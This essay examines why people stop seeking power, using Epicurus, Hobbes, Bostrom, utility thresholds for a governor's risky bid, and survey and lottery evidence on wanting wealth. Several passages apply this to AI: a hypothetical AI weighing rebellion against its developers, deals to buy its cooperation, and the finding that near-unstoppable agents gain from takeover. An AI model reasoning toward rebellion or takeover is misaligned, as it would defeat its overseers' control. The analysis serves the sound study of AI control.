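# Satiable desires, finite lifespans and discounting as limits on human ambition

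## The claim that people stop seeking power because they have enough or will die

Many people could gain more power than they do, where power means the ability to get the outcomes one wants, through resources, office or control over other people. A talented lawyer could run for parliament and a surgeon could build a chain of clinics, yet many settle for a good practice and free weekends. One explanation is that human desires can be satisfied, so past a certain point more money or rank adds little to a life. Another is that people have limited lifespans and give little weight to rewards decades away. Philosophers have argued over the limits of desire since antiquity, and the argument has returned in debates about artificial intelligence, where writers use human behaviour as a guide to what other capable agents would do.

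If intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals, the most intelligent people should hold the most power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, Dwarkesh Patel describes offering roughly that definition in conversation and being told that it would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. A narrower definition, such as skill with abstract concepts, leaves the puzzle of why the people with the most of that skill mostly don't hold power. "The physicists are not running the world," Patel writes. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made much the same observation in 2019 in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, arguing that those who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest.

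Neither piece offers figures, and an imperfect correlation between intelligence and power would produce some of the gap. If the two followed a joint bell curve with a correlation of 0.5, which is strong by the standards of social science, only about one in two hundred of the people in the top millionth for intelligence would also be in the top millionth for power. The absence of geniuses from government cabinets therefore means little by itself. But there still needs to be an explanation for why able people so often decline more power when they have the option.

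Some writers answer that intelligence brings less power than the puzzle assumes. Patel thinks power comes mainly from the authority and trust that get many people to cooperate with one person; Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate. By contrast, Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but died in poverty. *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation*, an online essay, uses "keyholder" power to mean the power a person has because the world already contains locks that fit him, such as a bank account that responds to his signature, a family name or the manners of an aristocracy. The essay describes intelligence as a talent for getting past locks that other people set up, and suggests that sudden jumps in power of that kind have been rare or absent in human history. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose objection appears in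 the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, also disputes that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power.

These accounts explain why a clever outsider fails to gain power. They are less helpful in explaining why a clever insider with connections declines a promotion, because that depends partly on how much the person wants power. In *Scrutinizing Meta's top AI scientist*, the journalist Billy Perrigo recounts an interview in which LeCun claimed that the smartest people do not want to dominate others. Perrigo objected that the people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun answered that many brilliant problem-solvers, including himself, have no desire to be anyone's boss. Both can be right. Most clever people may not want power enough to make the sacrifices it requires, while the few people who do, clever or not, get it. This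 doesn't explain why the majority want it so little.

### Goals, utility and time

People with no urge to dominate can still want power as a means to something else. A *final goal* is something a person wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something she wants because it helps her reach a final goal. When a mother saves money so that her daughter can go to university, the savings are an instrumental goal and her daughter's flourishing is a final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that some instrumental goals, including acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. If so, even a physicist with no wish to command others has a reason to want money and influence, because they would help her get a bigger laboratory.

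People do seem to want power mostly as a means to other ends. A commenter in the online discussion *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* lists admiration, luxury and doing a job well among the ends that money and power serve. But power can also be a final goal. *The Allures of Power* (Gidseg, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects could pay for power, in the narrow sense of determining what another participant received. Many valued it intrinsically.

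Economists reason about how much is enough using a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number so that they can model a person's choices as seeking the highest expected number (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by probability). *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), a paper on risky choice, traces the origin of utility theory to the failure of a simpler model, in which people maximise their expected wealth. The paper also offers a rival to utility theory, which is relevant to a gamble described below.

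Food is the standard illustration of *diminishing returns*, where each further unit of a resource adds less utility than the one before. A first bowl of soup relieves hunger, but a fourth is hard to finish. Scientific American's *Is Money Like Food?* contrasts this with corporations, which often act as if each extra dollar of profit were worth as much as the last. A *satiable desire*, such as thirst, can be met fully, or so nearly that more adds almost nothing. An *open-ended goal* is one that no amount of resources is enough to complete. For example, a missionary who wants to convert as many people as possible could always use another ship to reach more of them.

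Diminishing returns do not imply *bounded utility*, which is utility that cannot rise above a ceiling however much the agent has. A person whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth gains as much from going from $10,000 to $20,000 as from going from $10 million to $20 million. Each extra dollar adds less, but her total utility never stops rising as she gets richer. If a person's utility from wealth *w* is instead *w*/(*w* + 50,000), she has half of the maximum at $50,000 and nine tenths at $450,000, and a billion dollars would bring her close to the ceiling of 1 but never past it. That ceiling gives her a reason to stop that the first person lacks. Real people have many wants at once, and someone whose desires for food, housing and company are all satiable can still find unlimited uses for money if she also has an open-ended goal.

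A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which an agent's weight on future payoffs falls. At 5 per cent a year, a reward thirty years off counts for about a fifth of the same reward today, so a young official with that rate would place little value on a plan that makes him minister at sixty. A *planning horizon* is how far into the future an agent's goals reach, which is different from the length of the tasks the agent can complete. A mason who spends six years on a cathedral wall for the sake of each Friday's wages has a planning horizon of a week.

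### Epicurus on wants with a limit and wants without one

The idea that some desires can be fully satisfied is ancient. Epicurus (341–270 BC), who taught in Athens that happiness consists in freedom from bodily pain and mental disturbance, held that bodily pleasure stops increasing once the pain of want is gone. After that it only varies, so a second dish gives a fed person a different pleasure but not a greater one.

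Epicurus sorted desires by whether they are natural and whether they are necessary. O'Keefe (2021), in *The Normativity of Nature in Epicurean Ethics and Politics*, relays an ancient commentator's examples: a thirsty person's wish for a drink is both natural and necessary, a taste for costly dishes is natural but not necessary, and a longing for crowns and statues is neither. Desires of this last kind come from a groundless opinion about what a pleasant life needs. In modern terms, thirst is satiable, while the wish for crowns is open-ended. Epicurus divides wealth in a similar way in *Principal Doctrines*, where he writes that nature's wealth is limited and easy to get, whereas "the wealth of vain fancies recedes to an infinite distance".

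Epicurus considers security from other people a natural good, along with anything that really provides it, including fame. But he thinks that once a person is tolerably safe, with sufficient power and property, the best security comes from a quiet private life away from the crowd. Someone who keeps seeking power after that has misjudged what it was for. O'Keefe's example of this mistake is the belief that only the greatest possible wealth will make one safe.

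Epicurus gives only limited support to the claim that satiation restrains people. He was advising people to stop at security, and they would not have needed the advice if they did so of their own accord. The desires he considered limitless are also the ones most likely to lead someone to seek high office. His account explains why some people are content, but the ambitious people he regarded as confused may still be common.

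According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epicurus* (2005), Epicurus regarded the unacknowledged fear of death and punishment as the main cause of human anxiety, and anxiety as the source of extreme and irrational desires. On that view, the prospect of dying makes people more grasping, which contradicts the claim that mortality limits ambition. His remedy was to understand that unlimited time holds no more pleasure than limited time. People who understand this no longer need things they can get only through labour and conflict.

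### Bostrom on why an organization might hold back

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination, would use it to set up a single authority with no serious rivals or would hold back. He compares such a project to the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann favoured launching or threatening a first strike. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear materials and technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it. The United States lost its monopoly without having set up a world government by force or by agreement.

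Bostrom then lists factors that might hold a human organization back. The one closest to Epicurus is that human preferences over resources do not fit an unbounded, aggregative utility function. An aggregative function adds up the good in each place, so that two happy towns count for twice as much as one. A mayor who cares only about her own town, by contrast, gains nothing from a second. Bostrom says that a person will typically not stake all her capital on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will typically not risk all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of having ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, so refusing them suggests that the second fortune is worth less than the first.

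The refusal may have another explanation. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* argues that the expected value of wealth is the wrong starting point because it does not generally reflect what happens to one person over time. Someone who keeps staking everything on even odds will eventually lose it all. She could refuse for that reason alone, even if she wants a second fortune as much as the first.

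Bostrom's other factors are unrelated to having enough, though some look like it from outside. Instead of maximising anything, organizations may settle for whatever meets an adequate threshold, obey rules that forbid certain acts whatever the consequences, or act according to a role, as when a general refuses to join a coup because generals in his country do not do that. A person who stops at a threshold might still have gained from going on, so her stopping does not prove that her desire was satiable. Confusion and uncertainty also hold people back, since even successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised.

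Another restraint is the difficulty of coordination among conspirators. Bostrom supposes a group of a hundred in which sixty seize power and shut out the rest. Nothing then stops thirty-five of the sixty from shutting out the other twenty-five, or twenty of the thirty-five from shutting out the remaining fifteen, so each of the original hundred has good reason to uphold the norms that prevent the first move. The last restraint is the harm a bid for power would cause, which in the nuclear case meant the moral, economic and human toll of a world war. Bostrom adds that several of these restraints need not hold for AIs, because their returns to resources may not diminish and, as single unified agents, they would have no fellow conspirators to fear.

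Bostrom's list includes neither mortality nor discounting. He does not present it as complete, and the omission makes sense for organizations, since a state outlives its officials, but it is a gap for an individual ruler. In a footnote to the 2012 paper, he had written that a very high discount rate could discourage even an unrivalled agent from investing in new technology. But in another footnote, he wrote that discounting the future at a steady rate would not by itself bring an agent to a date after which further expansion stopped being worthwhile, because discounting reduces the present cost of a later expansion along with its present benefit. Discounting discourages an investment when the cost comes early and the reward late.

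### What each explanation requires

Satiation can explain human restraint only if the wants that power serves level off within reach of an ordinary successful career. Hunger does, but wants for rank and influence must too, at least in most people, and control over others must not be a final goal that people can never get enough of. Gidseg's subjects are evidence against the view that power is only ever a tool, but people can value something for its own sake and still get enough of it.

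For people to stop seeking power once they have enough, gaining more must also require some sacrifice. Bostrom's 2012 paper describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recount them, as long as recounting had no downside for it and no alternative promised more. Its modest goal therefore sets no limit on what it gathers. People are seldom in that position, because they have to give up evenings, friendships and sometimes safety for the next promotion, which makes a small gain easy to refuse.

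Short lives and discounting of the future can explain why people stop seeking power only if the rewards of power come late compared with the sacrifices made to get it. Expecting to die at eighty does little to deter a forty-year-old colonel from a coup that would bring him power within a week. People must also care little about what happens after they die, since a founder who wants a dynasty plans beyond her own lifetime. Finally, thinking about death must not itself increase ambition, and there is some reason to think it does. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) suggests that managers could strengthen men's motivation to seek challenging leadership roles by having them reflect on the legacy they hope to leave, but that reminders of mortality do not work the same way for women.

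Evidence could in principle distinguish the explanations. If people stop seeking power mainly because they have enough, ambition should fall as wealth and rank rise among people of the same age. If they stop mainly because they have little time left, ambition should fall with age among people of the same wealth and rank, and the slowest routes to power should lose their appeal first.

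## How having enough changes a gamble for power

Seizing power usually means risking something. A provincial governor who marches on the capital may end up ruling the country, or she may lose her province, her estates and her freedom. Whether the march is worth it to her depends on her chance of success and how much she values each possible outcome.

Let *c* stand for what she has now, which she keeps if she stays at home. If she marches, she gains *W* with probability *p* and otherwise falls to *L*, which is less than *c*. Her utility function *u* gives each of these positions a number. Staying is worth u(c) to her, and marching is worth p × u(W) + (1 − p) × u(L) on average. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the *threshold probability*, the lowest chance of success at which a bid for power is worth its risk to her:

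p* = (u(c) − u(L)) / (u(W) − u(L))

The numerator is the utility she would lose by failing, and the denominator is the difference in utility between failure and victory. If her present position already gives her most of that difference, the fraction is close to 1 and she will march only if she is almost sure to win. If victory would be vastly better than what she has, she will march even with a slim chance of winning.

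The formula assumes that the governor maximises expected utility. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) makes the same assumption about the agents he studies. He acknowledges that the assumption is substantive, and he doubts the usual argument that any highly optimised agent must satisfy it. Real people violate it in many ways, so the thresholds below show how a motive works but are poor predictions of what a particular governor would do.

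### The same gamble under three utility functions

Suppose the governor has 1 unit of resources, would have 0.1 left if she failed, and would control 1,000,000 if she won. With linear utility, u(x) = x, each additional unit is worth the same to her. Her threshold, the chance of success above which she would march, is 0.9 divided by 999,999.9, or about one in a million.

With logarithmic utility, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount. Going from 0.1 to 1 is one such increase and going from 0.1 to 1,000,000 is seven, so her threshold is one in seven, or about 14 per cent.

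Now let u(x) = −1/x. Failure has a utility of −10, her present position −1 and victory −0.000001. Failing would lower her utility by 9, and the gap in utility between failure and victory is 9.999999. Dividing the first by the second gives a threshold of about 90 per cent.

If the prize were a million times larger, the linear threshold would fall by a factor of a million, but the logarithmic one would fall only from one in seven to one in thirteen. Bringing the logarithmic threshold down to 1 per cent would take a prize of 1 followed by 99 zeros. With u(x) = −1/x, no prize brings the threshold below 90 per cent. Utility in this case always stays below 0, which is 10 units above the utility of failure, and the governor's present position already gives her 9 of those units. The threshold has a lower limit above zero only when utility is bounded.

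How much a governor would lose by failing matters just as much. For the governor with u(x) = −1/x, the floor equals the share of her holdings that she would lose. She would need at least a 50 per cent chance of winning if a failed march would take half of what she has, and at least a 99 per cent chance if it would take 99 per cent. Between these two cases, the linear governor's threshold rises only from one in two million to about one in a million.

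Having more to begin with also raises the threshold. In the earlier example, a person's utility from wealth *w* is *w*/(*w* + 50,000). If failure would leave her with nothing and success would bring unlimited riches, her threshold equals her present utility. It is 50 per cent if she has $50,000, 90 per cent if she has $450,000 and 99 per cent if she has $4.95 million. If people are like this, bids for power should be rarer among the comfortable than among the poor, given the same opportunities.

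People with little to lose are in the opposite position, because the threshold drops to zero as *c* approaches *L*. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote that a desire for ease and pleasure inclines people to obey a common power, whereas needy, hardy men who dislike their present condition tend to prolong wars and stir up sedition. He compared them to card players with a bad hand, who can hope to improve it only by "causing a new shuffle".

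Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical AI system that is deciding whether to rebel against its developers. If the system has linear utility and a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe, rebellion is worth as much to it as owning half the universe, so the developers would have to offer it more than half to keep its cooperation. The paper proposes training systems whose utility has a ceiling instead. In its main example, utility from *w* dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w), so $394 gives the system 98 per cent of its maximum utility, and the rest of the universe would add only the remaining 2 per cent. Such a system would choose a 51 per cent chance of $394 over a 50 per cent chance of ruling the universe.

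Forethought's deal works only if the system thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, so it fails if the system is sure it would win. Wants that are too easily satisfied cause a different problem. An agent that wants hardly more than $10 would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than earn $394 with a 51 per cent chance. An agent with modest wants is therefore less likely to attempt a large, risky grab for power, but may still find small, safe ones attractive.

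A ceiling on utility does not make an agent lazy. Forethought points out that a utility function of this kind describes choices between gambles, not how hard the agent will work. People tend to work less for an extra dollar once they are rich because they also care about the effort. A governor who won't risk marching on the capital might still accept a second province if the king offered it without risk or trouble.

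Forethought suggests that this kind of caution is plausibly a large part of why humans so rarely try to take over the world. That seems reasonable, but most people have no realistic chance of succeeding, so their not trying is weak evidence about their thresholds. Smaller choices provide better evidence, because economists can use them to measure how quickly extra money loses its value to people.

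### How fast marginal utility falls for people

The three functions above belong to one family, which economists call isoelastic:

u(y) = y^(1 − ε) / (1 − ε), or ln(y) when ε = 1

Here *y* is income and ε is the *elasticity of marginal utility*, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when income rises by 1 per cent. An elasticity of 0 makes utility linear, 1 makes it logarithmic and 2 gives −1/y. Utility has a ceiling only if ε is above 1, which matters a great deal for the gamble.

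Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *The Elasticity of Marginal Utility of Income for Distributional Weighting*, combined 1,711 estimates of this elasticity from 158 studies of the United States and the United Kingdom. The weighted mean is 1.61 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 2.05). At an elasticity of 1.6, an extra dollar is worth two and a half times as much to an American household with an income of $44,250 a year as to one with the median income of $78,400. To a household with $500,000 a year, it is worth about a twentieth as much as to the median household.

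With an elasticity of 1.61, the governor's threshold is 75 per cent, and larger prizes would not noticeably lower it. Across the confidence interval, the threshold runs from 36 to 91 per cent. Even at 36 per cent, she would be far more cautious than someone with linear utility, who would march on a chance of one in a million, but she would accept a gamble she was more likely to lose than win.

Most of the estimates come from how households spread their spending over time. If the value of extra money falls quickly as people spend more, they prefer to spend similar amounts each year, and a higher interest rate does little to make them postpone spending. Economists therefore infer the elasticity from how strongly spending responds to interest rates. Other studies use the demand for food, insurance purchases, happiness surveys, or tax schedules. Those using tax schedules rely on the assumption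 that governments try to make rich and poor taxpayers sacrifice the same amount of utility.

Acland and Greenberg report averages of 1.72 for the United States and 1.34 for the United Kingdom. Studies published before 2000 average 1.89, which would put the governor's threshold at 87 per cent, and later ones average 1.11, which would put it at 27 per cent. None of these differences was statistically significant when they controlled for country, date and method together, so they recommend using about 1.6 throughout. Individual estimates also vary widely. Among those based on spending over time, 14 per cent are negative, which would mean that extra money becomes more valuable as people get richer, and 26 per cent are above 5. With estimates this scattered, even a fairly precise average gives little guidance about any one person.

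How people spread their spending over time is also indirect evidence about how they gamble. The isoelastic function uses one number for both dislike of risk and dislike of uneven spending, but someone could be relaxed about waiting for money and still hate to bet it. Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova (2025), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, therefore collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies that separate the two. They found that published estimates tend to be too high because some results are more likely than others to be published. After correcting for this bias, they put average risk aversion at 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. For the governor, that is the difference between marching on a 14 per cent chance and refusing to march on anything below 90 per cent. The governor's utility also has a ceiling at the finance values, but not at 1.

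Some evidence puts the elasticity of marginal utility below 1. As people get richer, they pay more for small reductions in their risk of dying. James Hammitt argued in 2017 that the rate at which this payment rises with income sets an upper limit on the elasticity. A meta-analysis puts that rate at about 0.6, far below most direct estimates of the elasticity. If the elasticity were 0.6, the governor would march with only about a one in 400 chance of winning. Acland and Greenberg set this result aside because they think Hammitt's model simplifies how people feel about death more than the other methods simplify what they study. But Hammitt (2026) argues that every method of estimating how marginal utility changes with income rests on strong assumptions that researchers do not always recognise.

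| Elasticity | Where the figure comes from | Governor's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear utility, for comparison | About 1 in a million |
| 0.6 | Payments to reduce the risk of death | 0.24% |
| 1 | Corrected estimates of risk aversion in economics | 14% |
| 1.11 | US and UK studies since 2000 | 27% |
| 1.61 | All US and UK studies together | 75% |
| 2 | Low end of risk aversion in finance | 90% |

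The estimates make it very unlikely that people value money linearly. They are much weaker evidence that human utility has a ceiling, because they mostly come from ordinary incomes and modest changes in spending, while a ceiling concerns extreme wealth. An elasticity of 1.6 among households could fall below 1 among billionaires if they could buy newspapers and elections with money that no longer made them more comfortable. Acland and Greenberg concede that comparing the lives of households on $5,000 and $500,000 becomes quite abstract, and the governor's prize is a million times what she has. Surveys of how much wealth people want address the question more directly.

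The isoelastic function also fails to describe people's choices near zero. If ε is 1 or more, it implies that a person would refuse any gamble that risked losing everything, however small the chance of loss and however large the prize. Yet people accept such risks every day when they drive to work to earn a little more money.

### Limited wants that still call for more power

The example so far assumes that the governor who stays at home is certain to keep what she has. If people could lose what they have, even someone with modest wants may have good reason to seek power to protect what satisfies them.

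In chapter 11 of *Leviathan*, written during England's civil wars, Hobbes says that people in general have "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only when they die. He attributes this to insecurity as well as greed. Some people, he writes, would be content with moderate power, but they cannot be sure of keeping the means to live well without acquiring more. Even kings, who have the most power, work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad.

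Hobbes also believed that desire has no natural end. He thought that happiness consists in moving from one desire to the next, and that a king who has made himself safe begins to want fame from new conquests, or pleasure, or admiration for some skill. That contradicts Epicurus's view that pleasure has a limit. But Hobbes's argument about security works even if Epicurus was right, because a person can have enough food, comfort and respect and still worry that her neighbours will take them.

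Seeking power is only one response to that worry. Epicurus recommended a quiet private life. Hobbes thought that people who love ease, or who fear death and wounds, stop relying on their own strength and obey a ruler who can protect them. In a country with reliable courts and police, the wish for security may therefore lead most people to obey. It leads to competition for power where nobody can offer that protection, as between warlords or states.

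An agent with no enemies can still want more power to make its success more certain. Bostrom's example is an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose its utility is 1 if it has made 32 good paperclips and 0 otherwise, so that its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded. After making them, it might be 99.9 per cent sure that they all meet the specification. One round of tests could raise this to 99.99 per cent, and another to 99.999 per cent. Each round adds about a tenth as much as the one before, but it still adds something, so the agent keeps testing as long as testing has no downside for it.

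This behaviour comes from having a small goal but maximising the probability of achieving it. An agent that only required a 99 per cent chance of having 32 paperclips would stop once it reached that probability. Bostrom's agent has a ceiling on its utility, but it can never be certain that it has reached the ceiling, so it always has a little more to gain.

Bostrom extends the argument to an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could use resources from elsewhere to calculate better ways of running the planet and to build stronger defences around it. Each addition would bring much less benefit than the last, but would also take much less effort to acquire. Once the agent could build a space probe that made copies of itself, it could acquire most of the reachable universe with no more effort than the first probe took. Bostrom limits this conclusion to agents that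 can expand easily. Expansion may not be worthwhile for those that lack the technology or have rivals of similar strength.

People are nearly always in that more restricted position, and the threshold formula shows how much risk the wish for security could lead them to take. Suppose a person is already 99.9 per cent sure of keeping what she needs. More power can add at most a tenth of a percentage point to her safety, so if safety is her only aim, she should refuse any bid that carries more than a 0.1 per cent risk of losing what she needs. An agent like Bostrom's would accumulate endlessly, but only through steps that carried almost no risk to its paperclips.

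Tarsney reaches a similarly qualified conclusion with a more formal model. The model has a finite number of possible outcomes, so every agent in it has bounded utility. He finds that power is still useful for most of the final goals such agents could have, so bounded utility does not remove the reason to want power. But he also proves that in many situations, no general measure of power can rank an agent's options without some knowledge of its goals. We can know that a governor wants to be safe without knowing whether she will enlarge her army or sign a treaty with her neighbours.

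### Security over fifty years and over ten thousand

The value of extra power as protection depends on how long the agent needs protecting. If a person runs a 1 per cent risk each year of losing everything, her chance of keeping it for 50 years is about 61 per cent (0.99^50). Reducing the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent would raise that chance to 95 per cent. Reducing it again to 0.01 per cent would add less than five percentage points, and a further cut to 0.001 per cent would add less than half a point, so she soon reaches a point where more power hardly helps.

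Over 10,000 years, a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent of losing everything leaves only a 37 per cent chance of keeping it. Reducing that risk to 0.001 per cent would raise the chance to 90 per cent. An agent that expected to last that long would gain more than 50 percentage points from an improvement that is worth almost nothing to a person with 50 years to live.

The threshold formula can include this. Let *s* be the governor's chance of keeping what she has throughout the period if she stays at home, and suppose for the moment that victory would make her completely safe. Staying is then worth u(L) + s × (u(c) − u(L)), and marching is worth u(L) + p × (u(W) − u(L)). Marching is better if *p* is greater than *s* times her old threshold. With u(x) = −1/x, that threshold was 90 per cent, and the danger of staying at home lowers it as follows:

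| Yearly risk of losing everything | Chance of keeping it for 50 years | Threshold | Chance of keeping it for 10,000 years | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61% | 54% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 95% | 86% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 90% | 37% | 33% |
| 0.001% | 99.95% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

The governor still cares about security even though her life is short. In a dangerous country, where she runs a 1 per cent risk every year, the danger of staying at home lowers her threshold from 90 to 54 per cent. If the yearly risk falls to about 0.1 per cent, her threshold returns to almost 90 per cent. This may partly explain why comfortable people in stable countries seldom seek high office for their own safety. For an agent with a 10,000-year horizon, the threshold falls to a third even at a risk that the governor would barely notice.

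The table probably exaggerates people's motive to gamble. It shows only whether the governor still has her province at the end of the period, so losing it in the forty-ninth year counts as badly as losing it tomorrow. Someone who valued the years before the loss would have less reason to gamble. A long life also makes less difference to an agent with a high discount rate, which gives distant centuries little weight.

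### When seizing power creates new dangers

The calculation above assumed that victory makes the governor safe, which is often false. A ruler who has taken power by force may face plots from her own generals, uprisings and foreign armies. Let *r* be her chance of keeping what she wins throughout the period. The march is then worthwhile only if

p × r > s × p*

Suppose, using invented figures, that the governor runs a 1 per cent yearly risk of losing her position at home and would run a 3 per cent yearly risk as a usurper. Over 50 years, her chance of keeping her position would be 61 per cent as a governor and 22 per cent as a ruler. With u(x) = −1/x, she should stay at home even if she were certain to capture the capital. Seizing power for the sake of security can therefore leave her less secure. A governor with linear utility would still accept a 22 per cent chance of keeping a million-fold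 prize, because she does not want it for security.

Hobbes used this kind of reply against the fool, a character in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* who argues that breaking one's agreements is reasonable whenever it pays. The fool's strongest case is a crime so profitable that it puts the criminal beyond everyone else's power, such as seizing a kingdom. Hobbes answers that a rebel cannot reasonably expect to succeed, and that success would not make the attempt wise. Hobbes adds that the rebel teaches others to take the throne from him in the same way. In terms of the formula, the rebel's poor chance of success means that *p* is low, and the example he sets means that *r* is low.

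Hobbes adds that nobody can protect himself by strength or cleverness alone, so everyone depends on allies. A person who openly defends cheating his allies can keep them only while they fail to see the danger. Bostrom's hundred conspirators face the same problem, because the winners of one purge can become the victims of the next.

This reply is persuasive for people, who are similar enough in strength that others can combine to overthrow any one of them. Fear of others sometimes keeps rulers in power who would otherwise retire. A ruler who expects her successor to imprison her may be safer staying on the throne, even if she no longer enjoys ruling, because her bid for power has made a modest private life unavailable.

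Hobbes's answer to the fool is much weaker against an agent that needs no allies and that nobody could overthrow. The fool was describing exactly that situation, and Hobbes's main response was that nobody can reasonably expect to reach it. Tarsney finds that the usefulness of power predicts behaviour best for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. For such an agent, *p* and *r* are both close to 1, so the risk of failure that deters the governor almost disappears. A ceiling on the agent's utility still limits how much it gains from taking over, but even a tiny gain can be enough to make the attempt worthwhile.

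## Whether people's wants for comfort and wealth run out

The cautious governor stays at home because her province already gives her most of what the capital could. Researchers can most easily test whether real people are in her position by studying money, because they can count it and lotteries distribute it at random.

### How much people say they would want

The psychologists Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". They used 42 samples from 33 countries on six continents, surveying about 2,000 people in a first study and nearly 6,000 more in a repeat.

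Each person chose among eight hypothetical lotteries with the same chance of winning. The prizes started at $10,000 and increased tenfold at each step, up to $100 billion, which at the time would have made the winner the richest person in the world. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life*, explains that large sums usually require long hours, risky investments or even crime, and that he and Bongiorno wanted people to choose without thinking about those drawbacks.

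Someone with unlimited wants should always choose the maximum, $100 billion, but between 8 and 39 per cent of people did, depending on the country. In 86 per cent of countries most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. (The 86 per cent probably refers to samples, since it matches 36 of the 42 samples but no whole number of the 33 countries.) Reynolds (2022), in *Most of us don’t have a desire for unlimited wealth*, notes that choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million, and that few people chose $1 billion but many chose the maximum.

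For many respondents the limit was modest. Quartz reports the study's calculation that $1 million comes to only $25,000 a year for a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78. By the same arithmetic, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year, more than three times the median American household income. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reports that most of one group, apparently the Americans, said they would need at least €95 million.

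The people who chose the top prize of $100 billion tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. Gender, education, social class and a country's level of economic development made no meaningful difference. The top prize was more popular where people accept inequality and put the group before the individual, as in Indonesia, where 39 per cent chose it. But China doesn't fit this pattern, according to the University of Exeter's press release *Who wants to be a billionaire*. Only 8 per cent of Chinese respondents chose the top prize, compared with 32 per cent of Americans.

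Those who chose the maximum were also more likely to say they would spend it on social problems, although most still planned to spend it on themselves. Helping others can be an open-ended goal, like the missionary's, so some of these people may have had limited wants for themselves. But when asked about their values, they said they cared no more about other people's welfare than anyone else did.

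Diminishing returns, or even a ceiling on utility, would not make someone prefer $10 million to an equally likely $100 billion. A person whose utility levels off would still take the bigger prize or be indifferent. Those who picked the smaller prize may have thought that a huge fortune would make their lives worse, for example because they would need bodyguards. Or they may have answered a slightly different question, about how much money they would need. The lottery was also hypothetical, so nobody had to turn down real money. The study is good evidence that most people can name a finite sum that would pay for the life they want, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if they had $10 million and a chance to get more.

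### Whether new wants replace old ones

A person's idea of enough may grow with her income. Economists who responded to the 33-country study cited Richard Easterlin's analysis of American surveys from 1975 to 1991. The surveys listed ten goods, including a second car and a vacation home, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that people wanted about two more goods than they owned, and that this gap stayed the same as their incomes rose.

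Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable*, reanalysed the surveys using all 11,865 respondents. About a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. Bain says in *Is modern economics built on a lie* that Easterlin analysed selected subsets of respondents, such as people of a certain age in a particular year, and that some of the studies used education as a proxy for income even though the surveys recorded income.

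Bain says journal reviewers objected that ten goods cannot include everything a person might want. The objection is serious because a family that owns all ten has no unfulfilled wants on this measure, even if it is saving for a yacht, so richer people would report fewer wants whether or not their wants were satiable. Bain replies that the objection applies equally to Easterlin, who used the same list. He also notes that, in answer to broader survey questions, only about half of respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. This share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, which suggests that people's idea of enough depends partly on when and where they live.

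Reviewers also argued that the assumption of unlimited wants is a foundation of economics and that only very strong evidence could overturn it. Bain answers that none of them has shown him good evidence for it. One editor, an economics professor, told him that hardly any economists believe it literally. Economics doesn't depend on its being literally true, because resources can be scarce even if a third of people want nothing more, as long as the others want more than there is.

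Even the full dataset compares richer people with poorer ones, so it cannot show whether someone who buys a second car then starts to want a boat. Studies of people before and after they become richer are better suited to that question.

### What lottery winners and heirs do

Lotteries are useful for studying how wealth affects work because winners get their money through luck, not talent or ambition. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) compared players of three Swedish lotteries who had the same chances but won different amounts. Winning reduced earnings modestly, and by similar amounts across age, education and sex. A prize of one million kronor, about $140,000, reduced yearly earnings by 5.5 per cent of the average. Earnings fell almost immediately and stayed lower for more than ten years.

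Most of the fall came from shorter hours. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that a million-kronor prize cut the working week by 1.3 hours and led about two in a hundred winners to stop working. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation, and their income from self-employment fell. If a lack of money had kept many of them from more ambitious careers, some would probably have used the prize to start a business.

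The response was stronger in the United States. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) found that an extra dollar of unearned income in a given year reduced a household's earnings by about 50 cents, cut its tax on labour by 10 cents and raised its spending by 60 cents. Lottery winners therefore wanted both more goods and more free time.

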